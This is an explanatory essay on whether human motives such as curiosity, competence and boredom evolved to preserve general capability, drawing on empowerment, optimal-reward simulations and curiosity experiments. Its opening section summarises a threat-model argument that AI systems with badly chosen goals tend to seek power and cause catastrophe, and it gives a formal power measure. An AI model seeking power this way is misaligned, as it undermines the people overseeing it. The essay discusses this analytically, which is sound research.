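# Are core human motivations evolved heuristics for preserving general capability?

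## What does it mean to say that a motive exists to preserve general ability?

People pursue some things for their own sake. They want to run their own lives, be good at what they do, have people close to them and find things out, and they dislike being bored. Psychologists who study these motives mostly ask how they work and what happens to people who cannot satisfy them. Why humans have them at all is a separate question. One answer is that they are heuristics, rough rules that work well often enough, for preserving general capability, which is how well an agent could achieve a wide range of goals from its current position. An ancestor who practised skills, learned the terrain and kept allies would have been better prepared for whatever problem came next. On this hypothesis, natural selection favoured the motives because they preserved general capability, though people who feel them need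 not have that reason in mind.

Kaj Sotala proposed the hypothesis in this form in a comment on *The Catastrophic Convergence Conjecture* (TurnTrout, 2020), a LessWrong post by the AI safety researcher Alex Turner. The post argues that AI systems with badly chosen goals tend towards catastrophe because they have reason to take power. It also quotes a passage that treats boredom as a sign of how fragile human values are. Sotala wondered whether the values in question were so complicated after all. Autonomy, competence and relatedness seemed to Sotala to be different ways of raising one's attainable utility (AU). The dislike of boredom seemed to guard against getting stuck in a loop that would leave a person unable to ward off trouble. Perhaps "our motivations and values optimize for maintaining AU among other things", Sotala wrote, even if they do not feel that way from the inside.

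Turner, replying as TurnTrout, wrote more cautiously that selection seemed to have favoured at least some parts of human values because they were good heuristics for maintaining attainable utility. But Turner, who disclaimed expertise in the biology of motivation, did not know whether this made the values themselves simple or only the pressures that had produced them. The exchange was a few paragraphs long and included no evidence.

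Turner's reply did point to an academic predecessor, *Empowerment* by Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013). They begin by asking whether it is better to own a corkscrew or not. Most people would rather own one even with no bottle in sight, and surely without comparing the lives they might lead with and without it. Salge and colleagues infer that people rely on some internal substitute for that impossible calculation, one that responds to preparedness. Their "behavioural empowerment hypothesis" is that evolution has produced organisms which, when they have no specific goal, behave as if they were maximising their influence over what they will later perceive. They do not propose that any animal actually computes this quantity.

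### The five motives

Autonomy, competence and relatedness come from self-determination theory, a psychological theory of motivation. *The "What" and "Why" of Goal Pursuits* (Deci and Ryan, 2000) defines them as innate psychological needs that people must satisfy to grow and stay well. Competence is the need to master things and act effectively. Autonomy is the need to act from one's own interest or conviction, free of pressure, which is different from having many options. Relatedness is the need to be close to other people and have a place among them. Deci and Ryan give the example of a man who becomes absorbed in playing a piece of music at the keyboard. He would not get the same pleasure if someone forced him to play or if he felt unable to master the piece.

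Curiosity is the wish to find things out without having a use for them in mind. Sotala's comment did not include it, but it belongs with the other motives because Salge and colleagues give it as an example of a motive that stands in for survival, since a curious animal ends up, on average, with a better model of its world. Boredom is the unpleasant state of wanting something to engage with and finding nothing, and it pushes people to change what they are doing.

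### Measuring general capability

"Ability" is vague enough to fit almost any motive after the fact, so formal definitions are useful. The simplest is attainable utility, the most value an agent could obtain from its present situation, as judged by a given goal. A broken leg greatly reduces a mountaineer's attainable utility but barely affects a novelist's.

Power removes the dependence on a single goal by averaging over many. Turner (2019), in *Optimal Farsighted Agents Tend to Seek Power*, defines it for an idealised world of separate states, through which an agent moves one step at a time:

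POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[V∗(s) − R(s)]

Here s is the agent's present state, and R is a goal, written as a function that gives each state a number for how good it is by the standard of that goal. V∗(s) is the attainable utility, the largest total the agent could collect from s onwards by acting as well as possible. The total discounts future value by γ (gamma), a number between 0 and 1, so value one step away is multiplied by γ, value two steps away by γ², and so on. E is the average over goals drawn at random from a distribution that the user of the formula has to choose. The formula subtracts R(s), the value of the present state, because the agent can no longer change which state it is in now. Multiplying by (1 − γ)/γ turns what remains into an average per step, so that power stays between 0 and 1 if the values of the states do.

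Suppose each goal gives every state a value drawn evenly from 0 to 1. If the agent is in a state that leads only back to itself, and its goal gives that state the value r, it collects r at every future step. Without R(s), this comes to r · γ/(1 − γ). Multiplying by the factor in front, (1 − γ)/γ, leaves r, which averages 1/2, so the agent's power in the loop is 1/2. If the agent is instead at a fork with three exits, each a state in which it will stay for good, it takes the exit with the highest value under its goal. Its power is then the average of the highest of three random draws. For n draws that average is n/(n + 1), so three exits give a power of 3/4 and nine give 0.9. Delay lowers power. If the agent must spend one step in a corridor before it reaches the three-way fork, and γ is 0.9, its power in the corridor is 0.1 × 1/2 + 0.9 × 3/4, or 0.725.

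Empowerment leaves goals out altogether. It is the greatest amount of information, in bits, that an agent's actions could carry to its later observations:

Empowerment = max over p(a) of I(A; S′)

A is the action and S′ is what the agent's sensors register afterwards. I is the mutual information between them, or how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other, and the maximum is taken over every probability distribution p(a) over the available actions. Salge and colleagues show that when each action has one certain result, the formula reduces to the base-2 logarithm of the number of distinguishable outcomes the agent can reach. The loop therefore has log₂ 1 = 0 bits of empowerment, and the fork has log₂ 3, about 1.58 bits.

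When results are uncertain, an agent needs control as well as variety. *Empowerment Gain and Causal Model Construction* (2025), a study of how children and adults explore, illustrates this with light controls. A working dimmer dial is more empowering than a two-way switch, but a dial that lands on a random brightness at each turn is less empowering than the switch, despite its variety. To put illustrative numbers on this, the switch gives 1 bit of empowerment and a working dial with eight settings gives 3 bits. The random dial gives less than 1 bit because its user controls only whether to spin it.

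Empowerment and power rank the loop and the fork in the same order, but they can disagree elsewhere. A prisoner who can switch a lamp between forty settings has more than five bits of empowerment, yet can do almost nothing worth doing. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) proves that surroundings offering vast influence over things irrelevant to every goal a person might hold can score higher on empowerment than surroundings in which the person could reach all of those goals. In the paper's simulations of random one-step environments, empowerment, a measure of goal attainment and a third quantity between them were correlated, but agreed on the best state only about half the time. Turner adds that empowerment requires an arbitrary choice of how many steps ahead to look, and gives a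 small example in which the result depends on whether that number is odd or even. Since the hypothesis concerns the ability to reach many goals, power is the closer formal match.

One problem with power is that its basic formula assumes perfect play. Anyone in a shop could happen to choose the winning lottery ticket, but it would be odd to conclude that shoppers have the power to win the lottery. Turner fixes this by replacing the best possible course of action with the best one the agent knows. Suppose there are five lasting outcomes, two of which can be reached only through actions that are very hard to discover, and values are again drawn evenly from 0 to 1. An agent that knows nothing and acts at random has power 1/2. This rises to 3/4 once it can steer to the three easy outcomes, and to 5/6 once it knows how to reach all five. Curiosity and the wish for competence would have to be useful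 in this way, by increasing power through knowledge alone, and plain empowerment misses this benefit. Salge and colleagues concede that an agent maximising empowerment is satisfied in a highly empowered state however little it knows about its surroundings.

The choice of goals is a harder problem. Suppose one of the three exits is always worth 1 and the others are always worth 0. The fork then has power 1, but so does a state that leads directly and only to the good exit, so the extra exits add nothing. Turner mostly assumed that every state draws its value from the same distribution, because a sufficiently tailored distribution could make almost any behaviour look useful for most goals. The same problem applies to the claim that a motive preserved general capability among early humans. They were more likely to have some goals than others, and the claim has little content unless its defender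 says roughly which goals were likely.

The mathematics also doesn't imply that people maximise power. In May 2023 Turner added a note to *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, an informal post presenting the theorems. He wrote that the post was correct in its narrow technical claims but "practically irrelevant to alignment", because it gave an unrealistic picture of what reward functions do in machine learning. The formula still holds as a description of situations, but it doesn't provide a mechanism that would lead machines or people to seek power.

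### Three claims that can come apart

Biologists distinguish two kinds of explanation for an animal's behaviour. An ultimate explanation gives the behaviour's function, the effect for which selection favoured it. A proximate explanation gives the mechanism that produces the behaviour now. Both can be true of the same behaviour. In an example from Salge and colleagues, an animal that touches fire pulls away because it feels pain, not because it has considered its health and the risk of death. Pain is a proxy, something a motive responds to because it usually accompanies what mattered for survival. Deci and Ryan similarly observe that play is adaptive for children, though children do not play in order to feel competent.

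"People want competence because it preserves their general capability" can mean at least three things. The selection claim is that natural selection favoured the motive because it tended to build or preserve general capability. The tracking claim is that the motive today rises and falls with real changes in capability. The value claim is that people ultimately value capability rather than what the motive is directed at.

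The taste for sweetness shows that such claims are independent, if we consider energy instead of capability. On the usual account, selection favoured a liking for sweetness because it marked ripe fruit and other food rich in sugar. Yet the tongue responds to the shape of certain molecules, and saccharin produces the same pleasure while providing practically no energy. In a supermarket full of diet drinks, the tracking claim fails but the selection claim is unaffected. The value claim is even weaker, since plenty of people who love dessert would happily have it without the calories. The tracking claim can also hold where the selection claim fails. A hiker who picks food by the calorie count on the label has a preference that tracks energy almost perfectly, although reading labels did not help the hiker's ancestors reproduce. And a long-distance runner may value energy enough to swallow gels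 that taste revolting.

Sotala writes that motivations "optimize" for attainable utility, which is closest to the tracking claim. Turner's reply endorses a version of the selection claim, but only for some values. The idea that human values might turn out to be simple depends on something more like the value claim, which neither of them argued for.

Evidence for the tracking claim is easily mistaken for evidence for the selection claim. *Intrinsically motivated humans and agents in open-world exploration* reports that Brändle and colleagues found that adults playing an alchemy game created the elements that opened up more reactions, as an agent seeking empowerment would. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) cites studies in which people associated low empowerment in a control task with frustration. These results bear on tracking but leave the selection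 claim open, since a person can also learn within one lifetime that options are useful and that losing them is annoying.

### Testing a motive

Tracking, meaning whether the motive responds to real gains in ability, is the easiest of the three to test. If an experimenter offers two equally pleasant tasks, and only one teaches something useful elsewhere, a motive that tracks capability should favour that one. The experimenter has to measure ability separately from people's beliefs about it. Salge and colleagues similarly distinguish an agent's actual empowerment from its own estimate, which depends on a model of the world that may be wrong. A motive that follows the estimate will seem to track ability as long as people judge themselves accurately, but will fail to track it when they don't, for example because a teacher praises everything.

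Another test is whether a motive persists when its object no longer contributes to ability. If it does, the selection claim could still be true, just as our liking for saccharin is compatible with the standard account that we evolved to like sweetness because it signalled calories. But persistence is evidence against the claim that the motive tracks ability. Whether it also tells us what a person values depends on what they know. People may enjoy a diet drink equally whether they picked it up by mistake or bought it on purpose, but only the deliberate purchase gives us reason to think that they don't value sweet drinks for the calories.

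The selection claim is the hardest to check because nobody can rerun human evolution, but researchers can ask whether a rival function explains the motive better. Without that comparison, the hypothesis risks being trivially true. Hunger, fear and the urge to sleep all help keep an agent alive, and a dead agent has almost no power, so in a loose sense every useful motive preserves general capability. A motive supports the hypothesis only if it tracks the breadth of what someone can do more closely than it tracks a particular benefit, such as food, safety, mates or surviving children. A parent's love for an infant is weak evidence for the hypothesis. Parents give up years of sleep, money and freedom of movement, which narrows what they could otherwise do, and the child's survival explains their love without appeal to general capability.

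## Why would natural selection reward anything other than survival and reproduction?

Anyone who thinks natural selection favoured curiosity or the wish for competence because they preserved general capability has to explain why it didn't instead produce a creature that wanted only descendants. Such a creature would eat or learn the terrain only when doing so helped it reproduce. A creature that also enjoyed puzzles would sometimes work on one while its rival was out finding food, so selection would seem to favour the rival.

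Singh, Lewis and colleagues (2010), in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, offer an explanation that can be simulated on a computer. They use reinforcement learning, a branch of AI in which a program (the agent) tries out actions and learns which ones bring more numerical reward. Normally the programmer chooses a reward that matches the task. Singh and colleagues instead asked which reward would lead an agent to the highest fitness over its lifetime. Fitness means reproductive success for an animal and the number of meals eaten in their simulations.

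### The optimal reward framework

The framework nests one search inside another. In the inner search, an agent starts life with some reward function and spends its lifetime learning how to collect that reward in whatever world it finds itself. The outer search plays the part of evolution. It compares the lifetimes that different reward functions lead to, and picks the function that yields the most fitness on average:

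r∗ = arg max over r ∈ R of E[F(h)], with h ∼ ⟨A(r), W⟩ and W ∼ P

A is the agent, including how it learns and all its limitations. R is the set of reward functions it could have, and r is one of them. W is a world drawn at random from a distribution P, and ⟨A(r), W⟩ stands for agent A living in that world with reward r. h is the history of that life, and F(h) is its fitness. E averages over the possible worlds and over chance events within each life, and "arg max" picks the r with the highest average fitness. The agent never sees F and has only r to guide it.

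One of the candidate reward functions in R rewards only fitness, so the best function in R can't, by definition, do worse than that one. Only an experiment can show whether another function does better and what it rewards.

The r in the formula is a primary reward, one built into the learner from the start. The evidence suggests that at least the motive to explore is built in. Singh and colleagues review the findings that turned most psychologists against the view, implied by Clark Hull's influential mid-twentieth-century drive theory, that animals come to like exploring only because it has led them to food or relief. Hungry rats will sometimes explore an unfamiliar space instead of eating, and will cross an electrified grid to reach one. Monkeys press a bar for the chance to look out of a window. Children explore so soon after birth that they have had little time to learn that exploring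 leads to food or relief. Exploration also keeps its appeal without further pairing with food, whereas a learned reward would lose its appeal. These findings don't show what benefit led selection to favour the motive.

### The boxes world

The first experiment took place on a grid of 36 squares, divided by walls into four rooms. Two of the four corners each held a box, and which two varied from world to world. A closed box contained prey that the agent could eat. When the agent opened a box, it had one time step to eat the prey before the prey escaped. An open box had a one-in-ten chance of closing at each step, and once closed it contained food again.

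Singh and colleagues tried about 54,000 reward functions. Each assigned a number to every combination of the agent's hunger and the state of the two boxes, regardless of the agent's location. In one version of the experiment, food was available throughout a life of 10,000 steps. In the other, life lasted 20,000 steps and the boxes stayed empty for the first half, so nothing the agent did during that time could raise its fitness directly.

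In both versions, the best reward function outperformed the best one that responded only to eating. When food was available from the start, the best function gave a reward of 0.1 or 0.2 for opening a box, even though opening a box does nothing for fitness unless the agent then eats. When food was delayed, it gave a hungry agent −0.05 at most times but only −0.01 for opening a box. Because the agent was always hungry in the first half of its life, opening boxes brought the highest reward available, and it spent that half running between them. By the time food arrived, it had learned where the boxes were and how to reach them.

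The agents with the best reward kept moving between the two boxes. In most of the worlds this was the most productive way to feed, because a box took ten steps on average to close and the walk usually took fewer. Agents whose reward responded only to eating tended to wait beside one box for it to close. Some reward functions made agents play even more, keeping both boxes open more of the time, but these agents ate less because they didn't stop to take the food.

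*Where Do Rewards Come From?* (Singh, Lewis and Barto, 2009) reports a similar result from the same group's earlier experiment with water. Drinking added nothing to fitness, but a thirsty agent could not eat. Of 3,240 reward functions, every one that outperformed the best purely food-based reward made thirst unpleasant. The optimum was again narrow, and agents that found thirst too unpleasant neglected their food.

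### The foraging world, and how an agent gets stuck

The second experiment used a smaller world and a more sophisticated agent. Three dead-end corridors ran side by side on a grid of nine squares, and a worm lay at the far end of one of them. The agent could detect the worm only when on the same square. As soon as it ate the worm, a new one appeared at the end of one of the other two corridors. The agent lived for 10,000 steps.

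This agent built a model of its world by counting. If it had taken an action in some situation ten times and a certain result had followed in four of them, the model gave that result a probability of 4/10. It then worked out the best plan according to the model, and revised the plan after every step. Its reward had two ingredients:

r(s, a) = β_F · φ_F(s) + β_c · (1 − 1/c)

The term φ_F(s) is 1 if the agent has just eaten and 0 otherwise. The number c counts the steps since the agent last took action a in situation s. An action repeated on the next step earns a bonus of 0, one last taken two steps ago earns 1/2, and one last taken a hundred steps ago earns 0.99. The two β's are the weights that the outer search adjusts.

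Agents rewarded only for eating ate an average of 1.086 worms in a lifetime, while agents that moved at random ate about 61. With the best reward weights, 0.147 on eating and 0.989 on actions not taken recently, agents ate an average of about 409.

An agent that cares only about food does much worse than one that moves at random because its model of the world is missing a rule about where food appears. The agent plans perfectly given what the model contains. Before its first meal, every plan looks worthless, so it chooses at random and eventually finds a worm. From then on, the model contains one place where food has turned up. In reality, a new worm never appears where the agent ate the last one, so the agent would have to visit another corridor before it could find food in this one again. The model cannot represent that rule because it uses only the agent's current observations, which do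 not include where it last ate. It therefore predicts that walking out and back in may turn up another worm.

The agent walks out and back in, and finds nothing. Suppose it found the first worm on its first visit to that square. The model's estimate of the chance of finding a worm there then falls from 1 to 1/2, then to 1/3, and after 99 failures to 1/100, but never to zero. The model assigns a probability of zero to the ends of the other corridors, which have never produced a worm, and predicts that any action the agent has not yet tried in a given situation will have no effect. The agent therefore returns to the same empty square for most of its life.

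The successful agent has the same faulty model and expects the same imaginary worms. But it gets little bonus for repeating a recent move, so it leaves the corridor it has been searching and tries the others in turn. It still needs some reward for eating. Otherwise, it would eat a worm it was standing on only because it hadn't tried eating recently. This built-in preference for actions it hasn't taken recently resembles one common idea of boredom.

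### Rewards that make up for ignorance

Singh and colleagues conclude that a major function of such rewards is to compensate for an agent's limitations. The agents in the boxes experiment did not live long enough to learn the best behaviour from food rewards alone, though they could have done so with unlimited time in an unchanging world. The foraging agent was limited by its poor model, which more time would not have fixed.

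The economists Samuelson and Swinkels had reached a similar conclusion by a different route. Their paper *Information, evolution and utility* (2006) shows that an agent who fully understood how the world works would do strictly better if it cared only about its descendants than if it also cared about eating or sex for their own sake, because any other taste could only distort its choices.

Their model covers a single decision, such as whether to eat some food that may be risky to get. Let Δ be the true difference that eating makes to the chance of success, and δ the agent's own estimate of it. Success is worth 1 to the agent, and the act of eating has some extra appeal y, so the agent eats whenever y + δ is above 0. The best value of y is the one that satisfies

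E[Δ | δ = −y] = 0

The agent should be undecided exactly when eating makes no difference on average. If its estimates are right in the cases where eating and not eating look equally good, then y should be 0 and eating needs no pleasure of its own.

In one of their examples, the animal knows exactly how likely it is to survive if it eats, and that chance is a random number from 0 to 1. Its chance of surviving without eating is always 1/3, but it has no useful information about this, so its guess is also a random number from 0 to 1. When the two options look equally good to it, eating gives a true chance of 1/2 on average and going hungry gives 1/3, so the animal is too willing to skip meals. The best remedy is a taste for food worth a third as much as survival.

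Samuelson and Swinkels argue that evolution can change an animal's tastes more easily than it can give the animal better beliefs. A small mutation can make an animal like carrots a little more, but building in knowledge of vitamin A and its effects on health would take far more trial and error. They credit Arthur Robson, another economist, with the point that a creature that cared only about offspring would have too few of them to learn from. Someone who has four children in a lifetime cannot use them to find out which of thirty plants are nourishing, but can learn quickly from how each plant tastes.

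In Samuelson and Swinkels's model, an act's appeal reflects the agent's error about its value, especially in close cases, so the strongest feelings need not attach to whatever matters most. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) might lead us to expect otherwise, because it describes an organism's instinctive values as its internal representation of the demands that natural selection makes on it. In the model, courtship needs no pleasure of its own if the animal likes sex and knows what leads to it. An urge can also vary with the setting, if people judge better in one setting than another. Cashews, for example, are harder to resist on the table than in the pantry. Samuelson and Swinkels suggest that our ancestors could judge fairly well whether a hunt was too dangerous, but not whether they could safely pass up food in front of them, because a famine might come after years of plenty.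 A stronger pull from food in plain sight would correct for that.

This is a better rationale for the hypothesis about general capability than the fact that capability is useful. The benefits of knowing the terrain or having practised a skill are remote and depend on problems that haven't arisen yet. A creature reasoning from its own short experience would probably undervalue them, and a built-in liking for exploration and practice would help correct that. But for the same reason, we can't infer how much general capability mattered to our ancestors from how much people enjoy learning. The enjoyment might be strong because the benefit was large, or because it was moderate and very easy to overlook.

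### From simulated agents to people

Both experiments by Singh and colleagues used tiny worlds, and in both the researchers chose in advance which variables the reward could depend on. In the foraging world, they included the time since an action was last taken because they expected a reward for exploration to help, and the outer search gave that variable a heavy weight. The experiment therefore shows that selection would favour such a reward if it were available, but it does not show whether selection would have produced it.

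Later researchers have partly removed this limitation. In *Evolved Intrinsic Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, Niekum (2010) kept the world with food and water but replaced the fixed list of candidates with genetic programming, which mutates and recombines small programs. The evolved rewards did better than the best one from the original search, and slightly better still when they could also use the agent's position. When Niekum added variables that were pure noise, evolution produced rewards that ignored them, with little loss of speed.

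Zheng, Oh and colleagues (2019), in *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?*, went further and made the reward a neural network that takes in the agent's entire life history. In one of their worlds, an invisible goal stayed in the same place throughout each life of 200 attempts but moved between lives. A useful reward there has to send the agent to new places until it finds the goal, then back to the same spot on every later attempt. They found that rewards for seeking information emerged when they were useful for the task, without anyone building in a value for novelty. The learned rewards also carried over to new kinds of agents and to worlds that worked differently, whereas copied behaviour did not transfer well. That fits the idea that evolution would pass on motives and leave each generation to learn its own behaviour. However, the researchers trained the network by calculating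 how each small change in the reward would alter the agent's learning, which natural selection cannot do.

The objection about size is weaker than it was in 2010. *Dual-Evolving Reinforcement Learning for Automated Reward Design* (2025) applies the same two-level idea to household tasks and mathematics problems. The rewards kept improving with each round, both on the problems used to select them and on separate test problems. But the designers chose the tasks, so these rewards are not much closer to the conditions in which human motives evolved.

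*Evolution of Fear and Social Rewards in Prey-Predator Relationship* (Kanagawa and Doya, 2025) comes closer to natural selection by simulating births and deaths instead of giving agents a fitness score. Prey gained energy from food, and predators gained it from eating prey. Agents with enough energy tended to reproduce, and those that ran out died. Newborns inherited only four reward weights, for eating, moving, seeing prey and seeing predators, and had to learn all their behaviour. After nearly 500 generations of prey, most prey in three of the five runs had evolved something like fear, a negative reward for seeing a predator. In the other two runs, most prey had a positive reward for seeing predators, but also a strong positive reward for seeing other prey. Both types could coexist in one population, with some relying on the group for safety and others on escaping by themselves.

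These results give reason for caution about inferring a motive's function from its object. Whether the agents evolved to like company depended on the dangers around them. In a version without predators, where the danger came from fixed pits that drained energy, they evolved to avoid one another. They also evolved a positive reward for seeing the pits, apparently because food collected nearby, a reason that would be hard to guess from the attraction alone. Where company did become rewarding, Kanagawa and Doya explain it by protection from predators, a specific benefit with no obvious connection to the ability to pursue many goals.

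The original experiments also do not establish the claim about general capability. An agent that opens boxes in its youth becomes better prepared only for getting food out of boxes. *Intrinsically Motivated Machines*, by Barto, Singh and Lewis, describes intrinsic motivation as a way to build up knowledge and skills for tasks whose details an agent cannot know beforehand. That is close to general capability, but their experiment also uses the boxes world, in which the task never changes.

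Google DeepMind researchers have since tested the broader idea more directly. In *Habitats*, Bolouri, Mehenni and Toyama (2026) used language models to write a changing population of reward programs and trained a separate agent on each. A reward survived only if its own agent did better on it than every other agent in the population, and better than chance. In one world, a simulated card table, agents could draw, play, retrieve and discard cards but had no set goal. The researchers then tested the resulting behaviours on ten tasks that had played no part in evolving them. A controller trained for 10,000 rounds to switch between 15 of these behaviours outperformed agents trained from scratch on each task for 20,000 rounds.

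So varied abilities, acquired for no particular purpose, can be an advantage when new goals arise. But *Habitats* does not show that natural selection would favour motives that lead to acquiring them. The system prompted a language model to look for gaps in the population's behaviour, and that model had learned from human writing what kinds of things are worth trying. The agents also did not have to find food while they learned to play cards. For an animal, the time and danger involved in acquiring skills it may never use count against the benefit.

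### Broad motives or many specific ones

If selection does favour rewards for things other than survival and reproduction, humans could have a few broad motives or many narrow ones, and psychologists disagree about which.

Deci and Ryan, whose self-determination theory supplies three of these motives, believe the three are broad. They argue that an animal that takes an interest in things and enjoys learning will adapt better to new conditions than one that learns only when rewarded. Such an interest could have led early humans to find new sources of food, understand how game migrated, or learn the skills and rituals of whichever group they were born into. Autonomy, in their account, helps a person coordinate all their other needs. They contrast this with a well-known experiment in which rats stimulated a reward centre in their own brains until they were exhausted and starving. Deci and Ryan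 accept that people also have many specialised mechanisms, but think the broad needs help determine when those mechanisms become active.

Many evolutionary psychologists are sceptical. David Buss has argued that psychological mechanisms are likely to be specific to particular domains. John Tooby and Leda Cosmides argue that what counts as success differs between domains. Good food, a good mate and a good hiding place have almost nothing in common that an animal could perceive, so a general instruction to do what works would give it nothing to act on. Douglas Kenrick and colleagues have proposed a list of fundamental motives, including self-protection, avoiding disease, making allies, gaining status, finding and keeping a mate, and caring for kin. They removed self-actualisation from the top of Abraham Maslow's pyramid of needs because, they argued, much of what people call self-actualisation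 serves status and mating.

The foraging experiment suggests that Tooby and Cosmides's argument holds for general motives that depend on something an animal cannot perceive, but not for those that respond to a simple cue. A reward for fitness alone was nearly useless to the agent, and a reward for general capability would face the same difficulty, since no animal can perceive how many goals it could achieve. But an animal can easily register how long it has been since it last took an action, and this cue means the same thing whether the action involves food, mates or hiding places. *Subjective functions* (Gershman, 2025) proposes another broad motive, in which an agent chooses its own goals according to how far it expects to do better than it has predicted. A goal loses its attraction once the agent has mastered it, and the agent moves on to others. Gershman doubts that appeals to natural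 selection give much practical help in working out the principles behind intelligent behaviour.

The two views make different predictions. If the wish for competence is broad, people in every culture should enjoy getting better at almost anything, including activities unlike anything our ancestors did, and should suffer when they have no chance to improve. If it is a collection of specific motives, people should be most interested in skills that help with problems like those our ancestors faced or that impress others. Their interest should also shift with circumstances, for example rising when they are looking for a partner and falling when they have a newborn to look after.

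A teenager might spend the winter learning to solve a Rubik's cube in under twenty seconds. Deci and Ryan would attribute this to a need for competence, while Kenrick would probably attribute it to a desire for status. Seeing the teenager continue to practise alone would not show which explanation is right, because a motive that evolved to win status could still operate without an audience, just as a taste for sugar still responds to saccharin. A better test would compare many skills that widen people's abilities equally but differ in how much they impress others. If status explains the motive, people should consistently prefer the more impressive skills, even when they expect no one to find out.

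The optimal reward framework allows for both narrow and broad motives, because the best reward depends on what stays the same from one generation to the next. In the boxes world, food always came from boxes, so the best reward was specifically for opening them. The place to look for food kept changing in the foraging world, so the best reward there was mostly for doing something different. Human ancestors faced some problems that hardly changed, such as infection and the helplessness of infants, and others that varied widely, such as which plants were edible and which tools their group used. One would expect them to have evolved narrow motives for the stable problems and broader ones for the rest.

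Even if people can take pleasure in mastering almost anything, that alone would not establish that the motive evolved to preserve general capability. Communities admire very different skills, so a motive that evolved purely to gain status would also need to be that broad.

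## Does curiosity track gains in knowledge and skill?

Curiosity is the easiest of the five motives to check against the tracking claim. Psychologists and computer scientists have proposed competing formulas for what it responds to, and these make different predictions about what people will choose to learn when the choice is theirs. If curiosity tracks general capability, it should be stronger where a person can learn something, and strongest where that knowledge is likely to be needed later.

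### Novelty, gaps and progress

The psychologist Daniel Berlyne, who did much of the early experimental work on curiosity, found that rats and people both explore what is new to them. On this view, curiosity is a response to novelty and fades as a thing becomes familiar. Berlyne also distinguished exploring to learn something specific from exploring to relieve boredom. Ady, Shariff and colleagues (2022) point out in *Five Properties of Specific Curiosity You Didn't Know Curious Machines Should Have* that Berlyne doubted whether seeking relief from boredom had much to do with curiosity.

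Novelty alone can't explain curiosity, because people are usually most curious about questions whose answers they half know. Loewenstein (1994), in *The psychology of curiosity*, explained curiosity as a feeling of deprivation that arises when someone notices a gap in what they know. In *The Curious U*, a review of seven theories, Ten, Oudeyer and colleagues (2025) write a later version of this idea as the product w · H, where H is how uncertain the person is and w is how much the question matters to them or stands out. Suppose someone asks which planet is the hottest. A person torn between Venus and Mercury has 1 bit of uncertainty, and a person who would guess at random among all eight planets has 3 bits. Uncertainty alone would make the second person more curious. The theory predicts more curiosity in the first person only if w is much lower for someone who knows nothing about planets.

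Loewenstein also wanted to explain why curiosity is so intense, passes so quickly and so often ends in disappointment. The disappointment is an early sign that the strength of curiosity may be a poor guide to the answer's value.

The third account came out of work on machines, by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber and later by Pierre-Yves Oudeyer, who built curious robots. It holds that curiosity responds to learning progress, the rate at which predictions or performance are improving:

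learning progress = earlier prediction error − current prediction error

*Curiosity and Metacognition* (2026) describes how such a machine works. One part learns to predict what will happen, and another tracks the prediction errors and gives a reward proportional to how much they have fallen. The machine usually picks the activity where it is making the most progress, but it sometimes tries a different one because otherwise it would never find new things to improve at.

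Take three tasks, and let the error be the share of predictions that turn out wrong:

| Task | Earlier error | Current error | Learning progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Already mastered | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Pure noise | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Learnable | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.15 |

A machine that seeks whatever it predicts worst will choose the noise and stay there, because practice never brings the error below 0.50. A machine that seeks sights it has rarely seen also gets stuck if the noise keeps producing new pictures. Researchers call this the noisy TV problem, after a television that flickers at random. A preference for moderate difficulty doesn't prevent it if the noise happens to look moderately difficult. The progress-seeking machine scores both the noise and the mastered task at zero, so it goes to the learnable task. Once its error there levels off at, say, 0.05, its progress is zero and it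 moves on.

But progress is hard to measure. Ten and colleagues note in a 2025 review that comparing scores over a short stretch gives unreliable estimates, while comparing them over a long one takes more time and data. On a task that is pure guesswork between two options, the difference between the score on seven guesses and the score on the next eight has a standard deviation of about 0.26, so luck alone will often produce an apparent gain larger than the real gain of 0.15 in the table. Researchers also disagree about whether the direction of change should matter. In *Why learning progress needs absolute values*, Chartouny, Girard and Khamassi (2024) propose counting any change in error, up or down. An agent whose predictions suddenly got worse because the rules had changed would then be drawn to the task, whereas the simple formula would drive it away.

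The learning-progress account of curiosity fits the hypothesis best. According to the same 2025 review, an agent that pursues progress and counts every task equally should end up with the broadest set of skills. Such breadth is close to general capability, although skill at tasks that never come up adds little to anyone's power.

### What people choose to learn

In *Humans monitor learning progress in curiosity-driven exploration*, Ten, Kaushik and colleagues (2021) tested whether people behave like the progress-seeking machine. Their 382 online participants saw four families of cartoon monsters and guessed which of two foods each monster liked. In the easiest family, one visible feature determined the preferred food. Another family added an irrelevant feature, and the hardest learnable one required combining two features. In the fourth family the preferences were random, so there was nothing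 to learn. After 15 compulsory rounds with each family, participants played 250 more rounds with whichever families they chose. Everyone received one dollar regardless of how well they did. The researchers told 196 participants to learn as much as possible about all four families and to expect a test, and gave the other 186 no goal.

The people with no goal spent 33.0% of their rounds on the easiest family and 23.4% on the random one, close to an even share of 25%. The people told to learn spent 36.9% on the random family, more than on any other. A low score looks like room for improvement, so trying to learn led them to spend more rounds on the one family they couldn't learn. Even so, 88 of them mastered all three learnable families, compared with 52 of those without a goal.

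To find out what drove the choices, Ten and colleagues modelled each family's appeal as a weighted sum of the player's recent score and recent progress. For over 70% of participants in both groups, this model fitted better than one with only the score or only progress. So people respond to progress, even when nobody has asked them to learn. But the average weight on progress was small, 0.08 without a goal and 0.06 with one, on a scale from −1 to 1. The standard deviation was over 0.6, so many participants must have tended to leave the families they were getting better at.

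Other experiments found a similar mixture. In *Contributions of expected learning progress and perceptual novelty to curiosity-driven exploration*, Poli, Meyer and colleagues let people move freely among environments with learnable but noisy patterns. People stayed longer where they were making more progress, and both expected progress and novelty influenced where they went next. In *Exploration in 4‐year‐old children is guided by learning progress and novelty*, Poli, Meyer and colleagues (2024) found the same two influences in 102 four-year-olds playing a hiding game on a touchscreen.

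Novelty can also clearly outweigh other motives for exploration. In *Novelty as a drive of human exploration in complex stochastic environments*, Modirshanechi, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested people in an environment similar to a noisy TV. Participants clicked through a network of 58 pictures in search of three goals worth 2, 3 and 4 Swiss francs, and had to reach a goal five times. Fifty of the pictures formed a random region, where two of the three buttons led to another picture chosen by chance and the third always led out. Only one goal was reachable in practice, and its value differed between participants.

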